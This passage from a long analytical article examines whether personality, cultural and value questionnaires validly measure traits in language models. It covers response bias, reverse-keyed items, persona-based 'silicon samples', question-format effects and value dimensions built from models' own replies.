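By the formula above, bias accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people and 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models. Five models answered all 300 questions with the same number, but the correlations stayed between +0.55 and +0.74 when those models were excluded.

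Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that training models to please users explains the bias, since such training should push them all towards agreement.

The percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that models ignore the content of four questions out of five. If every model agreed that it likes helping people and disagreed that it enjoys insulting them, all of them would be responding to the content, but their trait scores would be nearly the same. Even a small bias could then account for most of the differences between them. The 56 models did have similar trait scores, although most were near the middle of the scale.

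The panel also had fewer than 56 independent respondents, because different sizes of the same model counted separately. This makes the exact correlations less certain, but it probably can't explain why the correlation for every trait has the opposite sign from the one in humans.

Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between size and bias strength ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait, and was never statistically significant. The proprietary models did better. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly double it on openness and extraversion.

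Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average human respondent, and even the proprietary models were clearly more biased. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes noise. But averaging also cancels the biases of people who lean in opposite directions, so many individuals would look biased by this standard too. The comparison with the median person seems fairer, and it suggests that the best models are not far outside the human range. There were only ten proprietary models, too few to test separately what drives the differences among them.

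### Why a biased scale looks reliable

Researchers often cite a high Cronbach's alpha as evidence that a questionnaire works on language models. Under the response equation, if p is the proportion of reverse-keyed questions on a long scale, the average correlation behind alpha is roughly

average correlation = T + B(1 − 2p)²

where T and B are the shares of the variance in a single answer that come from trait and bias. If every question is forward-keyed, p is 0 and the bias counts in full. If half are reverse-keyed, the second term disappears and only the trait is left.

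The models' results followed this pattern. On the measures with few or no reverse-keyed questions, the average correlation was 0.61 and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which most researchers consider excellent. On the balanced measures, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one of the gambling tasks. Across all 29 measures, the proportion of reverse-keyed questions correlated with the average correlation at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. The relationship held when Meyer and colleagues reversed the answer options, showed the models earlier questions, or read answers from their probabilities. So a high alpha is weak evidence for a trait in models unless the scale is balanced.

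Earlier studies had found signs of the same problem. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured "agree bias", which equals twice the b in the response equation. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, compared with an average near zero for about a million people. Even GPT-4's value was higher than 89 percent of people's. When the three models answered another inventory as 100 different personas, alpha was at least 0.7 for each model, but the questions did not form the five expected factors.

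In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) asked three GPT models to complete two personality questionnaires 401 times each. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed questions, so it grouped questions by the direction of their wording instead of their topic. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some questions every time, which made factor analysis impossible. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its cruelty scores rose with its honesty and humility scores (a correlation of 0.40), while in people the two are negatively related (−0.33).

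The missing factors are weaker evidence against GPT-4 having a settled personality than they seem. If it had one, its traits wouldn't vary between runs, and no factor analysis of those runs could find them. Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population for this reason, and they point out that nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual. Meyer and colleagues used different models as respondents, so their results bear more directly on whether models differ in their traits.

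### Why personas can give a different answer

Serapio-García and colleagues, in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), reached a much more favourable conclusion using the same 300-question inventory. They reported that some models gave reliable and valid personality profiles, especially larger models trained to follow instructions. They needed variation for their statistics, so they had each model answer in the role of many randomly chosen personas.

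The response equation suggests how this result and Meyer and colleagues' could both be right. When one model answers as many personas, their descriptions can change θ, while b may stay about the same because the model is the same. A constant has no effect on correlations, so they can mostly reflect the trait. When each model answers once as itself, θ hardly varies and b varies a lot. The inventory may therefore measure differences between one model's personas but not between models, just as questions can form a scale across countries but not across the people in them.

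Personas don't always produce the human structure, though. Sühr and colleagues used the personas from Serapio-García and colleagues' study but still couldn't find the five factors. They suggest that the original study's longer inventory may have helped, or that the Google PaLM models it tested may be better at imitating a range of people. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024), which Serapio-García co-authored, also failed to recover the Big Five from OpenAI's models with two kinds of persona.

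### What carries over to cultural questionnaires

The figure of 81 to 90 percent doesn't carry over to cultural questionnaires, because Meyer and colleagues tested none and the size of the bias depends on the subject. It was larger on the risk measures than on the personality inventory (0.51 compared with 0.30 on their index). The method still applies, since cultural questionnaires also contain questions that point in different directions.

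The Values Survey Module calculates each index from differences between answers, so a preference for high or low numbers cancels out if it shifts every answer by the same amount. A model that gives every question the same answer scores exactly the constant C. This score can still mislead, because the usual choices of C will probably make a model that ignores the questions look like an ordinary country.

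A tendency to choose affirmative words does not cancel out in the power distance score. The most affirmative answer is 5 ("always") on the question about whether subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, but 1 ("strongly agree") on the question about avoiding structures with two bosses. A model that leans towards affirmative answers will therefore give a higher number on the first question and a lower one on the second, and both changes raise its score. A shift of half a point on each adds 25 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 25 points, which is most of the gap between Finland and France. In the personality inventory, high numbers mean agreement, so the forward–reverse correlation can't separate a preference for high numbers from a preference for agreeing.

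Response bias might also help explain why the power distance questions fail across countries. When two of a scale's four questions are reverse-scored, bias alone makes the average correlation between questions after scoring minus one third of what it was before. Gerlach and Eriksson's alpha for 57 countries implies an average correlation of about −0.12. National habits in using the answer options could alone produce that figure if they made the answers correlate at about 0.36 before scoring, but nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

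A preference for high numbers partly cancels out on the traditional–secular axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map, because a 10 on the importance of God is a traditional answer and a 10 on abortion is a secular one. It can't cancel fully because the questions have different weights and different numbers of options.

Comparisons of single questions, like Pourdavood's, have no such protection, but the answers can rule out a simple bias. Claude chose 10 when asked how justifiable homosexuality is and 1 when asked the same about parents beating children. A preference for one end of the scale can't produce both answers. Claude's liberal answers therefore depend on the content of the questions, even if bias explains much of the difference between Claude and other models.

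A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give the map's ten questions to Meyer and colleagues' 56 models, along with versions that reverse the wording or the order of the options. If the models that gave the most secular answers to one question also did so on the others, in both the original and reversed versions, that would be some evidence that the secular axis exists for models.

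### Changing the format of the questions

Two other studies did use cultural questionnaires and varied how they presented the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on the World Values Survey and Pew surveys. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its label. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The temperature was 0, so random sampling can't explain the shifts. With shifts this large, the country nearest to a model may depend on whether the researcher lists "strongly agree" first or last.

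A model's answer can also depend on which options it is given. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in 11 countries, following an earlier study that had found the model valued them unequally. GPT-4o chose a neutral option every time one was available, but preferred some countries to others when there was none. The map's question about trusting other people also has only two options, so a model's answer may not reflect much of a preference either.

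In another experiment, the models rated cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking the models for reasons changed the ratings significantly on three of Hofstede's six dimensions. On indulgence, the most common rating went from 1 to 4. The ratings also changed when the models played a job applicant instead of a hiring manager. Khan and colleagues count this as instability too, which is less convincing because applicants and managers may have good reasons to judge a letter differently.

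Khan and colleagues then tested whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. They divided 75 countries among the five models, which answered Hofstede's questionnaire on behalf of each country. They grouped the countries by their scores on one dimension, then on two, and so on up to five. Groupings based on a few dimensions predicted the held-out ones little better than chance, and agreement became high only when the groupings included many more dimensions.

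This is a good reason not to call a model "American" just because it matches the United States on individualism. But the published scores of real countries gave much the same result, so the test doesn't reveal a fault in the models. Hofstede also meant his dimensions to describe different things, so we shouldn't expect power distance to predict indulgence well.

(In a further test, the models answered on behalf of 15 countries, and their answers were much more scattered than the human ones. Part of that is to be expected if the human points are national averages.)

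*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) compared multiple-choice with free-form answers. Five models answered the map's ten questions and Hofstede's 24 as a 52-year-old married man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. Reversing the scale or the order of the options changed the results considerably. GPT-4o's answers matched the Bangladeshi survey on eight of the map's ten questions in the normal order but four in the reverse order. DeepSeek-R1's matches with Germany fell from seven to four.

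In the free-form versions, the models gave their opinion of a statement such as "Abortion is always justifiable", and GPT-4o converted each reply into a survey answer. Its conversions were about 96 percent accurate in a manual check of 200 replies. Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match human cultures better when they can answer freely. They note that ordinary multiple choice gave the best match in only 13 to 33 percent of comparisons on the map's questions. But they compared four formats, so each would come first about 25 percent of the time by chance.

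The free-form versions of Hofstede's questionnaire produced more statistically significant correlations with the published scores, but many of these come from ranking only three countries. A model that guessed would get the order right a sixth of the time.

Free-form answers don't remove response bias either. Each statement gives one end of the original scale, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will look secular on abortion. But free-form answers do show when a model avoids taking a position. About 5 percent of the replies for Germany and 5 to 7 percent of those for the United States fitted no survey answer, compared with none for Bangladesh. Some said that religion is a private matter. Kabir and colleagues think such replies reflect the values of secular societies. They may also reflect training to be careful about religion and abortion, although that wouldn't explain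 why there were none for Bangladesh.

### A signature is not yet a trait

The best evidence that models have stable profiles comes from Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine models 157 questions from seven questionnaires on personality, morality and related subjects, five times in Chinese and five times in English. They then trained a program to recognise the models from four of the five runs and tested it on the fifth. It identified the right model 81 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. When trained on answers in one language and tested on answers in the other, it was still up to 78 percent accurate.

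So a model's answers are not just random noise. But to recognize a model, the program only needs the model's answers to be more like its own earlier answers than like other models' answers. In the invented example, the program would identify all three models perfectly because one always answers 2, another 3 and the third 4, although they don't differ in any trait. Real response bias could also make models identifiable, since Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable within an inventory. Shao and colleagues could identify a model 67 to 78 percent of the time just from which questions it left unanswered.

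A reproducible signature counts as a trait only if answers to different questions about the same subject rise and fall together across models, including when the wording is reversed, and the resulting score predicts something outside the questionnaire. Shao and colleagues don't claim that their profiles meet this standard. They call them "behavioural signatures" and say that tests on other tasks are still needed.

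Claude usually repeated its answers to the World Values Survey, which is good evidence of a signature. This doesn't show that models differ along a dimension called self-expression, or that Claude's score on that dimension would predict its advice.

Coherent answers may not predict behaviour either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found five consistent factors across models using a test built for them, but the models' scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of the models' actual replies. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, scored as far less guarded than the average model on the self-report test, but the people who read its replies rated it slightly more guarded than average.

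## One model read as a population: answer shares and personas

If language models don't differ from each other the way people do, a model may be more like a population than a person. It learned from text by millions of authors who disagree about God, bosses and abortion, and it can continue text by any of them.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave an influential version of this argument. People usually talk about a model's bias as a single property. Argyle and colleagues argue that GPT-3 has many biases, each typical of a different group of people, and that the prompt determines which one appears. They wrote first-person descriptions of thousands of real respondents to American surveys and let GPT-3 answer as each of them. They call the result a "silicon sample". The share of the sample that gives an answer is

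share = Σ P(answer | description) × P(description)

The first probability comes from the model. Argyle and colleagues took the second, how common each description is, from a representative survey, because people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters.

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, go further and argue that a prompt doesn't have to select a person, since models also learn from log files and from code written by thousands of people. They see a model as a "superposition of perspectives", and each prompt brings out one of them. They gave GPT-3.5 Hofstede's questionnaire after short conversations about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke. All six scores changed significantly with the topic, and indulgence was higher after the joke than after the grammar conversation. Putting the questions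 in a different format, such as Python code, also changed all six scores.

This is good evidence that the model is not like one person with settled views, but weaker evidence that it is like a population, because a faulty instrument would also react to irrelevant things. The population reading is supported only if the prompts bring out answers that real groups of people give.

Another difficulty is that chatbots' further training on people's ratings may narrow the mixture. This can happen even though, as Kovač and colleagues point out, the raters are also many people with different backgrounds. If 60 percent of raters prefer one answer, a model trained to please as many of them as possible does best by giving that answer every time, and never the answers the other 40 percent prefer. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions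 in Language Models*, note that models with this training tend to spread their probability less evenly over the options, and Claude's identical answers across runs fit this pattern. However, the amount of such training had no strong effect on which countries their own model resembled. The training may therefore reduce the spread of a model's answers without much changing whose opinions they are closest to.

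### Probabilities as shares of respondents

Durmus and colleagues took the most direct route to a population. Their data set, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,203 questions from Pew's global surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They put the questions to one of Anthropic's models and treated the probability of each answer option as a share of respondents. If the model gives "agree" a probability of 0.3, it counts as a country where 30 percent agree. They then compared the model with each country:

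similarity = 1 − √(H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2)

P is the model's list of probabilities, Q is the country's list of shares, and M is the average of the two. H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how evenly a list is spread over the options. The square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Similarity ranges from 0 for lists with no answer in common to 1 for identical lists.

One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, and 41.2 percent of Americans chose it, so the average is 21.3 percent. If we treat all other answers as one option, the entropy is 0.103 for the model, 0.978 for the United States and 0.747 for the average. The entropy of the average is 0.206 higher than the mean of the other two, so the similarity is 1 − √0.206 = 0.55.

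| Respondents | Chose a strong economy | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.35% | 1.00 |
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.22 |

By the same calculation, the United States and Russia have a similarity of 0.63. On this question, the model is less similar to the nearest of the three countries than the United States is to Russia. Over the whole data set, the model was most similar to the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America, but that ranking doesn't show that it was close to any of them.

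Unlike a comparison of averages, this measure penalises a model for being too uniform. If a country splits 60 to 40, a model that always gives the majority answer has a similarity of 0.51, while a model that splits 45 to 55, with the wrong majority, scores 0.87. The measure's weakness is that it ignores the order of the options, so confusing "agree" with "strongly agree" lowers the score as much as confusing "agree" with "strongly disagree".

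Durmus and colleagues also asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. When the prompt named Russia, the model's answers became most similar to Russia's overall, but they overshot on some questions. About 31 percent of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model's figure was 0.8 percent when the prompt named no country and 73.9 percent when it named Russia.

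It's also unclear whether these probabilities represent shares of any population. They could instead reflect uncertainty about which answer fits the prompt, just as a sociologist can be 60 percent sure that most Russians prefer a strong economy without estimating that 60 percent of them do.

### What a population has to show

Suppose someone shuffles each column of Sweden's survey data separately, so that one Swede's answer about God ends up next to another's answer about abortion. Each question's average and spread stay the same, and so does Sweden's position on the map. But the correlations between questions disappear, and a row no longer holds one person's answers.

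A list of answer shares, like the shuffled data, doesn't show how answers to different questions are correlated. If 60 percent of a population accept abortion and 60 percent accept homosexuality, anywhere from 20 to 60 percent may accept both, and the correlation between the two can be anything from −0.67 to 1.

Anyone who wants to treat a model's answers as a population and score them on a country dimension should therefore check three things against real data:

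1. The average answer to each question is right for the group that the model is supposed to represent.
2. The answers are as spread out as those of real people.
3. The correlations between questions are right, both among the members of a group and among the averages of different groups.

A country dimension depends only on group averages and on how those averages correlate between groups. The spread and correlations within a group can be used to test the premise that the model resembles a population.

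If one model imitates many countries, correlations between the imitated countries test only the model's knowledge of the world. Placing the model itself among nations would still require comparing many models' averages, and none of the persona and answer-share studies in this section does that.

Repeating a prompt can't meet these requirements. For any set of described respondents,

total variance = average variance within a persona + variance between the personas' averages

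With a single prompt, the second part is zero, so repeated answers differ only by sampling noise. If each question is asked in a new conversation, each row of answers is as arbitrary as a row of the shuffled data.

A higher temperature usually increases sampling noise, but correlations between questions come from differences between personas. If the personas' average answers to two questions correlate at 0.6, and sampling noise makes up half the variance of each question, the individual answers correlate at only 0.3.

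### Every combination of ten traits

Personas can supply the missing variance, since each persona answers many questions. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli defined ten traits, including religiosity, trust and happiness, with two to four levels each, and used all 93,312 combinations. For each combination, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B wrote a profile with a name, a job and a plausible country, then answered the map's ten questions as that person.

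The personas covered a much wider area of the map than the countries, which Greco and colleagues attribute to the variety among individuals. People do vary more than countries, but the study's design also spreads the personas out. They are divided evenly among four levels of happiness, so a quarter are "not at all happy", which is surely far more than in an ordinary country.

The design also removes the correlations between traits. Because every combination occurs once, religious personas are no more likely than the others to be proud of their nationality, although religiosity and national pride tend to go together in real surveys. Most of the traits also correspond closely to one of the map's questions, so a persona described as very happy and very proud will mostly repeat that when asked.

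Greco and colleagues divided the map into squares and looked for traits that the personas in each square shared. They found high trust together with great happiness in 21 squares, and low trust together with unhappiness in 15. They interpret this as a strong link between trust and well-being, but the two traits are unrelated across the full set of personas. Trust and happiness both raise the self-expression score, so personas with high scores tend to have both. The pattern follows from the map's formula and would appear even if trust and happiness were unrelated in real life.

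The formula could also explain why the more self-expressive personas were somewhat less secular. Its weights keep the two axes uncorrelated among real people, whose secular and self-expressive answers tend to go together. If the ten answers were unrelated to one another, the same weights would give the axes a correlation of roughly −0.3, judging from how much variation each component explains.

Greco and colleagues did compare the personas with real people on 36 other questions from the World Values Survey. They formed 45 groups by continent, education and urban or rural residence, and scored how closely the distributions of answers matched, with 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.79, and two smaller models did about as well. This figure is hard to judge without a baseline, such as the score for spreading the answers evenly over the options. The researchers also let the model choose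 the personas' ages, and nearly 99 percent were between 30 and 49.

They acknowledge that giving every combination equal weight shows what is possible but not how probable it is. Weighting each combination by how many real people have it could fix this, but then the correlations among the traits would come from the survey.

### Averages

The averages seem to be the easiest requirement to meet, at least when the descriptions contain the right information. In Argyle and colleagues' silicon samples, the Republican candidate's share of the vote was close to the human figure in 2012 (39.1 percent compared with 40.4). It was a little further off in 2016 (43.2 compared with 47.7) and 2020 (47.2 compared with 41.2). But the descriptions included each respondent's party allegiance, and GPT-3 matched the individual votes of strong partisans 97 percent of the time and those of independents only 53 to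 62 percent.

Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, built personas from the demographic details and values answers of 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey, but left out party preference. When the personas voted in a past national election, the largest party received 88 percent of the vote, compared with 42.6 percent in the real election. The country and models differed from those in the American study, so the missing party preference may not fully explain the result. When Özkan asked a model directly for the distribution of votes, it misplaced only about 5 percent of them. He attributes this accuracy to recall, because the election result was well known before the model's training ended.

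The cultural map also has a recall problem, since national results for its ten questions have been public for decades. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) show how familiar wording can mislead a model. People condemned a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" but were close to neutral when he did it "to shave him". GPT-4o-mini condemned both almost equally. Rewording the map's questions to change their meaning would help test whether a model's answers depend on that meaning or on the usual wording.

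Results across countries are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites simulations of the European Social Survey in which adding a country's name to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, so the other details in the descriptions contributed almost nothing to the differences between countries. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports that averaging the values of a country's neighbours estimates its level better than a language model does. For the 27 EU states, *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports correlations on one measure of 0.65 for Claude and about 0.19 for GPT and Grok.

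### Spread

Answers from persona populations usually vary less than those of real people. Özkan's Turkish personas had about half the standard deviation of the real respondents. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), the median model's standard deviation was 55 percent of the human one on one questionnaire about work and 47 percent on another.

Özkan gave groups of 40 personas a situation and a list of possible reactions. On average, 69 percent of each group chose the same reaction, usually the one that seemed most sensible. When he instead asked the model for the whole population's distribution, the most popular reaction got only 36 percent.

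Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 didn't restore the missing variation in the survey answers, because that variation was between personas. Longer backstories reduced the spread further. Asking the model for the whole distribution gave standard deviations 26 to 37 percent larger than the human ones.

A researcher can also correct the spread of the answers afterwards. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) does this without changing the averages. But a correction that only stretches the answers to a question by a constant factor doesn't change the correlations between questions.

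### Correlations

Argyle and colleagues regarded correlations as the most rigorous test of GPT-3. They gave it a respondent's real answers to eleven questions from a 2016 American survey, had it predict the answer to a twelfth, and repeated this for each question. The associations between the given answers and the predicted ones were on average within 0.03 of those in the human data, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is impressive, but each association paired a predicted answer with a real one, so GPT-3 never had to produce a full set of answers that fitted together.

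Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, ran a similar test with whole questionnaires. They used a panel of 2,058 people who had completed fifteen questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy and values. They told a model how one panel member had answered every question on one questionnaire, then asked it to complete a different one as that person. They did this for 40 people for each pair of questionnaires, correlated the real scores on the first with the simulated scores on the second, and compared that correlation with the one in the full panel.

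| Model | Agreement with human correlations over 139 pairs | Same sign | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.70 | 87% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.73 | 86% | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 0.70 | 83% | 0.19 |

The models were fairly accurate about which scales go together and in which direction, but not about how strongly. In the largest group of pairs, which had no close theoretical relationship, the human correlations were all between −0.23 and 0.37. The models' average errors there were 0.19 to 0.30, so guessing zero every time would probably have been more accurate. Some of this error is due to chance, since correlations based on 40 people are typically off by about 0.13.

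The models were worse at reproducing particular people. The simulated score on the second questionnaire correlated with the same person's real score at only 0.15 to 0.21. For Llama 3.1, the average correlation rose to 0.42 when the description included the answers to fourteen questionnaires. Not every member of a simulated population has to be an accurate copy of a real person, but these correlations show that one questionnaire conveys little about a person.

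Other work suggests that the models' correlations are often too strong. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, scales that were distinct in people merged into a single direction in the simulated answers, apparently because a model makes each persona positive or negative about everything. The best language model scored 0.81 for its correlations, while a statistical simulation without a language model scored 0.95. A factor analysis of such personas could find a very clear dimension because the model had exaggerated it.

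A finding by Williams and colleagues bears more directly on cultural dimensions. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), neither personas nor further training reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. Lee and Wang's study compared no countries, so it can't show whether correlations between countries are accurate.

### Whose population it is

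Suppose a model gives conservative personas a 90 percent chance of voting Republican and liberal ones a 10 percent chance. A sample with equal numbers of each will vote 50 percent Republican, and a sample with 80 percent conservatives will vote 74 percent Republican. The model is the same in both cases, but the researcher chose a different mix of personas, so the result depends on that choice as well as on the model.

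*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices researchers make besides the mix of personas: the model, its temperature, the amount of demographic detail and the method of obtaining answers on a scale.

The correlation between two scales can even depend on which one the model is given and which it completes. When Lee and Wang had Qwen 3.8 complete a conscientiousness scale from people's answers about empathy, the two scales correlated at 0.63. When they had it complete the empathy scale from the conscientiousness answers, the correlation was −0.41. Two scales have only one correlation in a real population, so these results can't both describe the same population.

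Personas can still be useful. For example, comparing Saudi and American personas of the same age and gender shows what a model associates with the two nationalities, even if the personas together don't form a realistic population.

A population that represents the model itself would have to come from prompts that describe nobody, and those prompts produce the least varied answers. Without a description, Llama 3.1 chose the midpoint for 60 percent of its answers on one of Lee and Wang's scales and never chose two of the five options, while real respondents used all five fairly evenly. Adding descriptions of real people restored most of that variety. But if those descriptions are of Swedes and the model's scores fall near Sweden's, a researcher learns very little about the model's own position.

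## Value dimensions built from models' own output

Nearly all the tests researchers have given to models come from research on people. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so even a reading of zero wouldn't mean what it means for a person.

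Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, so its loadings may not hold for models. The trait itself may not apply to models either, because human personality consists of differences in how people think, feel and behave, and nobody has shown that models differ in the same ways. Human-like average scores are weak evidence that a test works on models. In one reference sample, people's average Big Five scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a 1-to-5 scale, but a model that gives the same answer to every question also scores close to 3 on a balanced test, once the researcher reverses the scores for reverse-keyed questions.

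Before comparing scores, Sühr and colleagues would require a person and a model with the same level of a trait to have the same distribution of answers:

F(answers | trait, model) = F(answers | trait, person)

This is a strict form of the measurement equivalence that researchers look for between countries. A human test could in principle meet it, but models have already failed weaker checks, such as whether their answers to forward- and reverse-keyed questions agree. The alternative is to start from what models write and identify which values they express and how those values are related.

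### Where the value words come from

Psychologists derived the Big Five partly by collecting words, on the assumption that a language has words for the traits that matter to its speakers, and finding which words went together. Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to about 30 models in *Beyond Human Norms*, using a procedure called ValueLex. They asked each model to name its values, using 15 similar prompts and various sampling settings. They counted each combination of model and settings as a respondent, for a total of 525. Together, these produced 43,884 words but only 197 different terms.

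Eight of the 15 prompts told the model that it was a language model, so terms such as "accuracy" and "helpful" may describe its job rather than its values. Similarly, a woman asked for her values "as a nurse" will probably mention compassion, whatever she cares about at home.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, object that direct questions invite socially acceptable answers. They took most of their material from texts that models had written for other purposes, such as advice to users. One program picked out statements that expressed a value, and another named the value. Removing near-duplicates left 123 values. The researchers then wrote a request for advice about each value, gave all the requests to their models, and had another model rate the replies on every value.

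For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) began with 700,000 real conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which the reply called for judgement. Claude then labelled the values in its own replies. For example, advising an unhappy employee to reshape their role would count as "personal agency". This produced 3,307 labels. The most common were "helpfulness" (23.4 percent of conversations) and "professionalism" (22.9 percent), though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness. Human reviewers found that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8 percent of the time, but this doesn't measure how many values Claude missed.

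| | Rows of data | Method of grouping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biedma and colleagues | Word lists from 525 combinations of models and settings | Factor analysis of words that appear together, then clustering by meaning | Competence, Character, Integrity |
| Ye and colleagues | 693 combinations of 33 models and 21 prompts | Principal component analysis of value scores | Social Responsibility, Risk-Taking, Rule-Following, Self-Competence, Rationality |
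| Huang and colleagues | 308,210 conversations, 91 percent of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Clustering by meaning, in several levels | Practical, Epistemic, Social, Protective and Personal values |

### Clusters of words and dimensions of models

Huang and colleagues turned each label into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped labels whose numbers were close. They repeated the grouping to get 266 groups, then 26, then five. The method tends to put "patient autonomy" near "learner autonomy" because the phrases are similar, whether or not the replies that express one also express the other.

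The result is a taxonomy, which is useful for navigating 3,307 labels. But it has no loadings, and the method doesn't imply that a model with more of one practical value has more of the others. The five groups therefore aren't dimensions in the sense that power distance is.

ValueLex applied factor analysis to words that appeared in the same responses. A model that has just written "fairness" may continue with "transparency" because the two often occur together in text. This pattern reflects how people write lists, and it could appear even if all models had the same values. Biedma and colleagues then regrouped the words by meaning and had GPT-4 name the groups, so the final dimensions reflect differences between models even less.

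Ye and colleagues tested the co-occurrence method against Schwartz's theory of human values. The theory arranges ten values in a circle, so that neighbours such as stimulation and self-direction go together and opposites such as stimulation and security conflict. The correlations from ValueLex's words mostly contradicted the theory. This is an odd objection, because Ye and colleagues themselves doubt that a human value system fits models, and a departure from Schwartz might be what Biedma and colleagues hoped to discover. But Ye and colleagues are right on the more basic point that two values aren't correlated just because they appear in the same list.

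Of the three projects, only the one by Ye and colleagues scored every respondent on every value and correlated the scores. This is close to what Hofstede and Inglehart did with countries.

### What varies in the 693 rows

Ye and colleagues gave each of their 33 models a default prompt and 20 prompts that assigned it a desire, such as having an exciting life or obeying all rules and laws. A row's score on a value therefore has three sources:

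score = effect of the model + effect of the prompt + effect of the particular combination

The correlations mix all three. Suppose prompts account for 80 percent of the variance in each of two values and models account for the other 20 percent. If the values correlate at 0.7 across prompts and −0.5 across models, the pooled correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.46. A researcher would put both values on the same dimension, even though models that score high on one value tend to score low on the other.

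The prompts probably had a large effect on Risk-Taking. Most of them come from Schwartz's values, and several ask for excitement, security or obedience. Risk-Taking correlates at 0.58 with Schwartz's stimulation, −0.78 with his security and −0.72 with his conformity. It looks much like the opposition between change and stability that he found in people, and the researchers' prompts may have introduced it. Rationality is a better candidate for a new dimension. No prompt asked for logic or evidence, and its highest correlation with any of Schwartz's values is 0.47. However, it consists of only four values, and its alpha of 0.72 is just above the usual minimum.

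(Social Responsibility has a much more impressive alpha, 0.957, but it contains 43 values. With that many, an average correlation of 0.34 is enough. All 43 also load in the same direction, so a rater that is generous to some models could produce part of the pattern. Risk-Taking has loadings in both directions, which makes that explanation less likely.)

Whether it is valid to score a single model on these dimensions depends on how models differ when the prompt doesn't assign them a desire. As a first check, one could recalculate alpha for each of the five scales using the existing 33 rows with the default prompt. If the values within each scale were still correlated, a model's score would describe how that model differs from others.

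### From differences between models to differences inside one

Even a scale that passed this check wouldn't describe how one model's replies vary. Suppose that models with more empathy also tend to be more precise, but that each model shows more empathy and less precision when discussing a death in the family than when discussing tax. As in the invented example of the three countries, the average of the two scores could rank the models perfectly and still hide this difference, so a developer couldn't use it to learn how a model treats bereaved users.

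The values expressed in a model's replies vary a lot from task to task. Huang and colleagues found that "healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Even "transparency", the steadiest of Claude's values, had a standard deviation across tasks of 1.23 times its average.

Huang and colleagues can describe this kind of variation because their units of analysis are conversations, nearly all with closely related models. They can profile Claude without comparing it with other models. But the profile also depends on what people ask for, just as a simulated vote depends on the mix of personas.

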